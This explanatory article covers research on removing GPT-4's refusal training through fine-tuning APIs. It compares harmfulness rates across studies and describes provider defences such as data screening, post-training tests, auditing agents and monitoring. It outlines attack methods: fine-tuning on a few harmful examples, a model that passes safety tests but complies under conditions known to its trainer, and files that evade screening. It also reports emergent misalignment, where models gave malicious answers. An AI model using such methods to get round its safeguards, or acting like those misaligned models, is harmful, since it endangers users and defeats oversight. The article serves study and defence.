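# Qiusi Zhan's GPT-4 fine-tuning result and the debate over fine-tuning APIs

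## Fine-tuning services and refusal training in 2023

Companies that sell access to large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Some also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies a small set of example prompts and responses and the company trains the model further on them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that 340 examples were enough to remove most refusals from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The fine-tuned model answered about 95% of test requests that broke OpenAI's rules. The result bears on whether a company can safely sell fine-tuning, and on whether a model that stays on a company's servers is any safer than one that anyone can download.

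### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to follow or refuse instructions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward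 model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

RLHF adds to imitation by grading the model's own answers. A written demonstration shows one good answer, but a ranking also penalises the bad answers the model tends to give. The gain was large. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

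Refusal is one of the preferences that a developer can teach this way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that the company told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request. The model remained brittle on unsafe prompts and became overcautious on innocent ones; an early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI therefore added a copy of GPT-4 as a grader, which used a written rubric to sort each answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals on prompts known to be harmful and answers on prompts known to be safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that users could still get around the refusals with adversarial prompts, so monitoring was also needed.

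The reward model and the rubric shape the model only during training. Afterward, their effect remains in the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar, chemistry and German.

### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning changes those weights again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

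Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the finished model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the $m$ uploaded examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and the response $a_i$ that the customer wants. The term $-\log p$ is large when the model gives the wanted response a low probability, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. Training therefore makes the uploaded responses more probable, given their prompts.

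One use that OpenAI suggested for fine-tuning is a model that always replies in German. Suppose a bakery uploads 200 customer questions, each with a short German answer. If training raises the probability of one of these answers from 0.02 to 0.8, its contribution to the sum falls from 3.9 to 0.2, which the formula counts as an improvement. Suppose also that, before training, the model refused a request to forge a prescription with probability 0.99. That request is not in the bakery's file, so it has no term in the sum. If the changes that produced the German answers also lowered the probability of a refusal to 0.3, the drop would not change the sum, and the training procedure would have no signal to correct it.

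This doesn't show that the bakery's model *will* lose its refusals. The objective simply leaves the matter open, and whether refusals survive depends on how the weights for one behaviour overlap with the weights for another. (A customer who uploads examples of compliance with harmful requests is in a different position, because there the objective pushes directly against refusal.)

### Why the refusals might give way

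*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lays out, then disputes, an argument that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should almost never disturb refusals. If refusals depend on $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, a random step in that space puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions. With billions of weights, that fraction is tiny.

They reply that training steps aren't random. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's objective can bend the path towards them. Under their conditions, the drift into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the new task's curvature couples to those directions. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it scales as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness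 of the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply this early damage by sixteen. The theorem applies only to models and tasks that meet the conditions, and its simplest version assumes that the starting model already satisfies its developer's safety goals perfectly. Only experiments can show how often real fine-tuning jobs meet the conditions.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the objective above to fine-tune models on ordinary data with no harmful content or refusals. Models that had answered almost none of the harmful test requests answered up to 85.7% of them after 100 such examples, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10% in the main comparison. The researchers also decoded a model's intermediate layers before and after fine-tuning. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal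 now rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a stock refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. Fine-tuning had apparently left the recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but disconnected it from refusal.

The two papers partly disagree about curvature. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility to sharp curvature in the aligned model, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the relevant curvature about a hundred times flatter in most layers, and that fine-tuning sharpens it again near the output. They agree that refusal depends on a few directions, which is probably more important.

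The wording of refusals may be part of the problem. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, most of GPT-4's refusals were the same sentence. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and, separately, with a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, on prompts it had seen and on new ones, which looks more like memorising a string than learning a policy. Refusals that discussed the particular request lasted better under later fine-tuning, but models trained on them still gave harmful answers to between 59% and 70% of test prompts afterwards, across three pairings of model and dataset.

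All these internal measurements come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4 in this way, so they have to infer the mechanism from its behaviour.

### OpenAI's service

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4, to customers in August 2023. In its launch post, OpenAI said customers could use fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions more closely, format its output reliably or match a company's tone. It also reported that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could equal GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. Training on a 100,000-token file for three passes would cost only $2.40.

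Customers uploaded prompts with the responses they wanted and chose the number of epochs, or passes through the file. Qi and colleagues, who worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhan and colleagues both found that the number of epochs was the only training setting they could change. OpenAI ran the training on its own machines, kept the weights, and gave the customer an address for using the new model.

In the launch post, OpenAI made one specific safety commitment. To "preserve the default model's safety features", it would screen training data for unsafe examples using its Moderation API, a classifier for content that may break its rules, and a second moderation system built on GPT-4. Screening the data was a sensible first safeguard, since a malicious customer could control little besides the uploaded file. But the post did not include a promise to test the fine-tuned model. If ordinary data can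 weaken a model's refusals, as may happen in the bakery example, even a perfect screen for unsafe examples would let that data through.

The same post said that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would come in the autumn. On 6 November, however, OpenAI announced only an "experimental access program" in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). It said that GPT-4 needed more work before fine-tuning brought the gains customers had seen with GPT-3.5, and that developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply as "quality and safety" improved. GPT-4 fine-tuning was therefore not generally available when Zhan's team did its experiments. The team had access because it was red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in collaboration with OpenAI. An ordinary customer in November 2023 could not have repeated the GPT-4 experiment, although the team used the same kind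 of interface that customers had for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Fine-tuning access compared with open weights

Security researchers usually distinguish attackers who hold a model's weights from attackers who can only send it text. Fine-tuning through an API falls in between, because the customer can change the weights without seeing them. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues called this "gray-box" access in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023).

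Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2 has far more freedom. They can choose the training method and settings, train for as long as their hardware allows, edit the weights directly, examine which parts of the model produce refusals, and try again in private as often as necessary. Any filter the developer supplied with the model is optional. The developer can't see any of this and, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point pointed out in 2026, can't recall the model once it is public.

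Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service, so the provider can reject a training file, test the fine-tuned model before switching it on, log what the customer asks, block answers before they reach the customer, and withdraw access. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes automated classifiers and human reviewers that look for misuse, with warnings, suspensions and, in severe cases, bans for users who persist. A provider can also shut the whole service. In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and it will accept no new training jobs from its remaining customers after 6 January 2027.

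A provider may use these powers badly or not at all. Some of them also come too late, since a ban doesn't take back an answer that the customer has already saved. The closed service also offered attackers in 2023 something open weights didn't, which was access to GPT-4, a model well ahead of those available for download. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that closed models with fine-tuning are much closer to open ones in risk than the policy debate usually assumes.

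### Zhan's paper and the claims at stake

According to Zhan's web page, Zhan, the paper's first author, had started a doctorate in computer science at Urbana-Champaign only that August. Daniel Kang, the paper's senior author, was Zhan's supervisor. Co-authors Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu and Akul Gupta worked at the same university, and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked at Stanford. Zhan and colleagues published the work in June 2024 as a short paper at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Zhan has since worked mainly on attacks against AI agents, including instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

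The paper ended with a modest call for more research on protecting models. Concluding from its result that fine-tuning services are dangerous requires three claims, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

- Fine-tuning removes refusals easily. This depends on how many examples an attacker needs, what they cost, how each study decides that an answer is harmful, and whether the model remains as capable as it was.
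- Providers cannot prevent it. A successful attack on the service of November 2023 shows that the checks of that month failed. The claim needs attacks that go on working once a provider screens the data, tests the finished model and watches how customers use it.
- Serious harm follows. A model that has stopped refusing has to give answers that are correct, that a person could not easily have found elsewhere, and that someone can act on.

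## Experiments on removing refusals by fine-tuning

### The GPT-4 experiment

Zhan and colleagues started with 598 requests meant to break OpenAI's usage policy. Three undergraduate assistants wrote 78 of them, and the other 520 came from a public collection that researchers use to test refusals. The team randomly set aside 59 requests for testing. From the rest, it made 340 training pairs, each with a harmful request and an answer that complied, and uploaded them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

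One author then gave the models the test requests, and another graded the answers. The grader called an answer fully harmful if it complied without trying to dissuade the user, and partly harmful if it complied but added some discouragement. The harmfulness rate includes both kinds of answer.

The original GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each complied with 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), while the fine-tuned GPT-4 complied with 56 (94.9%). With only 59 requests, the fine-tuned model's rate is somewhat uncertain, and its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%. The four requests the original GPT-4 accepted were about gambling, tax advice, multi-level marketing and payday loans, so it had refused nearly all the plainly dangerous ones.

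Fine-tuning did little damage to GPT-4's abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 0.820 to 0.813, and its score on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, fell from 0.533 to 0.514. The largest drop was on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, from 0.851 to 0.821. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.690 on MMLU and 0.392 on AGIEval, so the fine-tuned GPT-4 kept most of its lead over the weaker model.

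The team also trained GPT-4 on random subsets of the 340 pairs. Training on a tenth of them, roughly 30, still brought the harmfulness rate close to 100%, although more of the answers were only partly harmful.

Zhan and colleagues estimated that the whole procedure would cost less than $245. About $180 of this was for preparing the data, mainly for people's time in writing requests. OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the team took the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo and multiplied it by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for generating text. That gives $0.24 per thousand tokens. The training file had 87,743 tokens, so one pass would cost 87.743 × 0.24, or about $21, and three passes would cost about $63. The paper's figure is $63.18. It doesn't state the number of passes, but three is the only whole number that fits. (The paper also prints the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080 per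 thousand tokens. This looks like a slip for $0.008, which is what OpenAI charged and what the arithmetic requires.)

### Weaknesses of the test

The training and test requests came from the same two sources. To see how the model handled less familiar requests, the team wrote 16 harder ones on subjects such as theft, malware and hatred of particular groups. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of them directly (63%), with a Wilson interval of about 39% to 82%, entirely below the interval for the main test. The team got answers to the other six over several turns of conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing. Fine-tuning therefore weakened refusals well beyond the training file, but the 95% figure is probably too high for unfamiliar requests.

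Other experiments make it unlikely that the shared sources explain most of the result. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples. They then tested the models on 200 questions from three categories left out of the training data. The models had answered 0–25.5% of these questions before training and answered 98–99.5% afterwards. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model on 300 harmful examples that were not specifically about code. It then complied with 92–98% of harmful coding requests on three tests, more than after training on harmful code.

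The grading in Zhan's test also rested on one person's judgement. The grading was single-blind, but blinding can't have hidden much, because most of the original GPT-4's refusals were the same sentence. For the same reason, refusals were easy to tell from answers, and grading errors can't plausibly account for a jump from 4 to 56. The harder matter is how bad the 56 answers were. The headline figure merges full compliance with compliance that came with a warning. The grader also judged whether an answer was useful for the malicious request, and the team reports no check of whether the dangerous answers were *correct*. A confident answer with a wrong step in it would have counted as a success. (Zhan and colleagues list two further limits themselves: they used one source of training answers, and they tested only GPT models.)

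### Ten examples, and ordinary data

A month earlier, in October 2023, Qi and colleagues published a larger test on a weaker model. They assembled 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's policy forbade, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate includes only answers that scored 5, so it is stricter than Zhan's.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Using more examples made little difference, with rates of 87.0% after 50 and 91.8% after 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, was slightly more resistant. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to about 80% after 50. The 11 categories included malware but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so an answer could get the top score without being dangerous.

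Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on data with no harmful content. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. A similar set called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Llama's rate generally rose more when the researchers used a higher learning rate or smaller batches than its official recipe recommends. The bakery in the earlier example ran this risk, which is much smaller than the risk from a malicious file.

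The results for GPT-4 were more complicated. Pelrine and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested it on 520 requests in December 2023. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of touchy questions with safe answers raised its harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets in succession raised the rate to 80.8%, but 1,000 Alpaca examples alone raised it only to 1.3%. All these rates were measured with a prompting aid, extra text that encouraged the model to begin answering. The original GPT-4 refused even with the aid. Without the aid, the model that had scored 80.8% scored 3.5%, so it would have seemed safe in a simple test. FAR.AI's summary for a general audience, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), gives the 81% figure in its main text and mentions the prompting aid only in a footnote.

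| Study | Model | Training examples | Test and grader | Harmfulness rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 59 requests; one author | 6.8% → 94.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 330 requests; GPT-4 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (ordinary) | 330 requests; GPT-4 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 harmful | 330 requests; GPT-4 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
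| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 harmful | 200 requests; keyword rules, then people | 0–25.5% → 98–99.5% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 with safe answers | 520 requests with a prompting aid; GPT-4 | 0.8% → 71.2% |

It's safer to compare figures within a row than to compare the last column between rows. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automatic graders on the same models after training on Alpaca. The grader that looked for compliance generally gave higher rates than the one that looked for harmful content, because models often answered dubious requests harmlessly. Some of the gap between two studies may come from their choice of grader.

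The basic finding has carried over to later models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to make Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, comply with more than 70% of requests on each of three tests, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals in much the same way. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) covers 16 models, including two versions of Google's Gemini and one GPT model.

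### Why a few examples are enough

OpenAI used tens of thousands of prompts to train InstructGPT, and Meta used about 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2, so it is odd that ten examples can undo so much training. The best explanation so far is that refusal training mostly changes how a response begins.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

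$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A model that starts to comply with probability 0.001, and continues with probability 0.9 once it has started, complies about once in 1,100 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, the model complies 81% of the time without having learned anything new about the subject of the request.

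*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports several signs that real models work like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests. The researchers also tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no refusal training. When they started its answers with an apologetic refusal, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from its training text that an answer that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing. A token-by-token comparison on harmful answers showed that the base and chat models differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

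Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes its largest corrections to the opening tokens. In the made-up example above, the first token of a harmful answer adds 6.9 to the sum that training minimises, while a later token with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1. Qi and colleagues tracked this in Llama-2-7B-Chat as it trained on 100 harmful examples. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

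They also tested the explanation by changing the training objective so that it strongly penalised shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly penalised later shifts. Training on the harmful examples then gave a harmfulness rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. The model still learned ordinary tasks, though it got 37.4% of school mathematics problems right instead of 41.7%. Protecting the first five tokens should not have helped nearly so much if refusal had depended equally on the whole response.

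Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response because the base model tends to continue whatever it has started. After a few refusal tokens, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training has little left to correct. They prove that if the model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the training signal at that position is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how sensitive the model's raw scores are to its weights. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the limit is $0.2C$. But they measured probabilities nearer 0.5 in Llama models, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which guarantees no reduction. The theorem describes an ideal case, so the measurements support only the general tendency.

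Changes to the first few tokens can't fully explain how fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the response. The model then kept its refusals better through ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful examples could still remove them. Tian and colleagues selected 32 requests for which a coding model, after harmful fine-tuning, still gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 0.9. In 22 of those cases, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. When Guo's team supplied a refusal phrase, the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers only halved, whereas the base Llama 2 became almost harmless. Fine-tuning on harmful answers seems to make a refusal less likely and also to weaken the link between a refusal and what follows it.

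Like Guo's team, Tian and colleagues found that models can stop refusing harmful requests but still carry information that distinguishes them from harmless ones. After they trained three models on 300 harmful pairs, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. A simple classifier reading the models' late layers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Because the classifier was trained afresh on each model, this shows that the information remained, but it doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism survived intact.

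### Changes beyond refusal

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work.

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The effect appeared after training on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training on good advice or correct code. One model trained on bad car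 advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

One of their experiments rules out lost refusals as the main explanation for this. They repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four models, fine-tuning the two GPT models through OpenAI's service. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. As a control, they trained each model the same way on secure code.

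| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost 32 points after fine-tuning on insecure code and 11 after fine-tuning on secure code, the control, so about a third of its decline may have come from fine-tuning itself. The GPT models lost nothing after secure code. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a sample of MMLU questions after insecure code, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation for the bad answers.

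The cause is less certain than the effect. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that a model that learns to give bad answers in one field becomes more like a type of character who would give bad answers in most fields. Costa and Vicente think the model also gets worse at playing distinct characters. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in the role of various people, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. It also rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so part of that change is again a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

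Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies a good deal from one test question to the next, so a provider that asked only a few questions could miss it. It is also easy to reverse, if someone knows to try. Wang and colleagues eliminated it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning that model on 200 harmless examples.

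## What providers did with their fine-tuning services

Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results to OpenAI, which changed its service in response. When they ran their method again, they found that OpenAI was filtering some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder. But their training examples still passed the checks when they wrote the paper. They did not report the harmfulness rate for the second run or how many prompts the filter stopped, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

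OpenAI has since added checks, as has Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

### Screening the training data

OpenAI was already screening uploaded data in 2023, but not very effectively. Qi and colleagues tested the fine-tuning service's screen with the 100 harmful examples they had used against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it flagged none of them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. Of two other public tools for detecting toxic text, Perspective flagged 4% of the instructions and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. Part of the reason is probably that such tools mostly detect abusive or explicit language, and a harmful answer can be polite.

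When the researchers used GPT-4 as a grader, it gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. A much better screen was therefore possible in 2023, using a model that OpenAI already had. Qi and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had set its own screen conservatively. That would make sense if it wanted to avoid rejecting legitimate customers, and the GPT-4 result doesn't show how many of those a stricter screen would reject. (A grader that flagged every file would also catch all 100.)

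Better grading also has limits. The same team made a second file of only ten examples, and none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged it. Training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (2025), Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that checking examples one at a time cannot by itself prevent misuse.

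Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a screen of training data for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the data exceed a set severity in any category, the training job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds. The list has no category for fraud, malware or other crime, so a neutrally worded guide to defrauding pensioners might not fall under any of the four.

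### Testing the model after training

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illicit acts, according to its current guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. If the share of examples that pass in any category falls below that category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of content it screens for in training data.

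This kind of test fills an important gap because it can detect lost refusals whatever data caused them, in the bakery's model as well as in a malicious one. Even a crude test should have caught Zhan's GPT-4, which answered about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests.

But a model can pass the test and still be unsafe in use. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered 4.2% of harmful requests in their ordinary test and 63.3% under conditions known to the person who trained it. The companies' documentation also omits the numerical thresholds and the number of test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much a model's safety can weaken before it fails.

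Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a more thorough check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the training file and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read the examples, question both models, and run a safety test adapted to what it found in the file. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

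The team tried this on eight published attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times with each set of tools. They had trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and report that the attacks got past the existing defences. This is evidence that a skilled attacker could still beat OpenAI's checks in 2025, but it doesn't show how many attacks those checks stop, because the team chose attacks for being hard to detect.

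The table gives the share of audits of malicious jobs that raised an alarm, at three rates of false alarms on harmless jobs.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question both models, run an adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
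| Use all the tools, including code and summaries of the whole file | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result is a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false alarms, from 90 detections in 160 audits of malicious jobs and one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless ones. A threshold high enough to exclude that false alarm would cut detection to 6.2%. The test included only five harmless jobs, so the false-alarm rate on a real service could easily be several times higher or lower. In a second, steadier design, a lead agent reviewed ten separate audits before deciding. It detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, although it could only read the data and question the models.

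Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cause problems if few jobs are malicious. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the reported rates, the agent would catch 56 malicious jobs and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only about one alarm in 19 would be real, so the provider would have to either have people review the flagged jobs or turn away many honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

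Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless job taught a model Kashmiri, and that model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. An auditor that is good at finding weaknesses will find some in models that nobody meant to damage. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade their agent. The agent might do better with a stronger model than Sonnet 4, or with longer investigations than the current 20 or so turns.

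### Filtering and monitoring the deployed model

A provider can also check what the fine-tuned model writes. According to Microsoft's *Transparency note*, OpenAI's models on Azure run with guardrails (formerly called content filters) and abuse detection. The service's code of conduct also applies to fine-tuned models.

Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes the second of these systems. Classifiers look for harmful text in prompts and answers, and other software scores the customer's pattern of use, giving higher scores for frequent or severe violations and for repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A second review follows, usually automated, and Microsoft employees may look at unclear cases. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who don't fix it, or whose abuse is severe or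 repeated.

Monitoring has a large advantage over the earlier checks because a model that passed its safety test must still produce harmful text to be useful to an attacker, and the provider then has a chance to see it. But a classifier can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless. Microsoft also lets some customers with highly sensitive data opt out of human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate.

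It is hard to say how much this layer adds. No output filter blocked GPT-4's harmful answers to Zhan's team in 2023. But the team was working with OpenAI, so its experience doesn't show what would happen to an ordinary customer who sent such requests for weeks.

### Changing how the provider trains

None of these checks changes the training itself. A provider can also make training less damaging, because it controls the software and can add its own data.

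Qi and colleagues tested mixing examples of refusals, or safety examples, into the customer's file. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was 91.8%. It fell to 72.1% with 10 safety examples added, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100. Ten safety examples also cut the rate for the small file that no screening tool had flagged, from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better.

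These gains are large, cost very little, and don't depend on recognising the harmful examples. But none of the mixtures restored the original model's rate of under 6%, and the researchers did not measure whether the added refusals made the models worse at the customer's task.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, proposed a more elaborate defence. Before offering a model to customers, the provider trains it so that harmful examples produce only small changes in its weights. During fine-tuning, the provider then gives each example in a batch its own weight, based on how the model regards it:

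$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(a_{\text{ref}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a response, $a_i$ is the customer's response to prompt $x_i$, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is a stock refusal, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the customer's response is 20 times as probable as a refusal for an ordinary question, but a refusal is 20 times as probable as the customer's response for a harmful one. With $\tau = 1$, the ordinary example gets 400 times the weight of the harmful one. The method therefore gives less weight to examples whose prompts the model was already likely to refuse.

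The researchers tested the method on files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. For Llama-2-7B, averaged over four tasks, the harmfulness rate was 7.04%, compared with 33.57% after ordinary fine-tuning, and task accuracy was slightly higher (63.5% against 62.6%). On school mathematics alone, averaged over three small open-weight models, the harmfulness rate was 0.92%, compared with 23.51% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama on mathematics, the preparatory training cut the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the weighting cut it to 4.4%, and adding extra training to keep refusals probable cut it to 1.2%.

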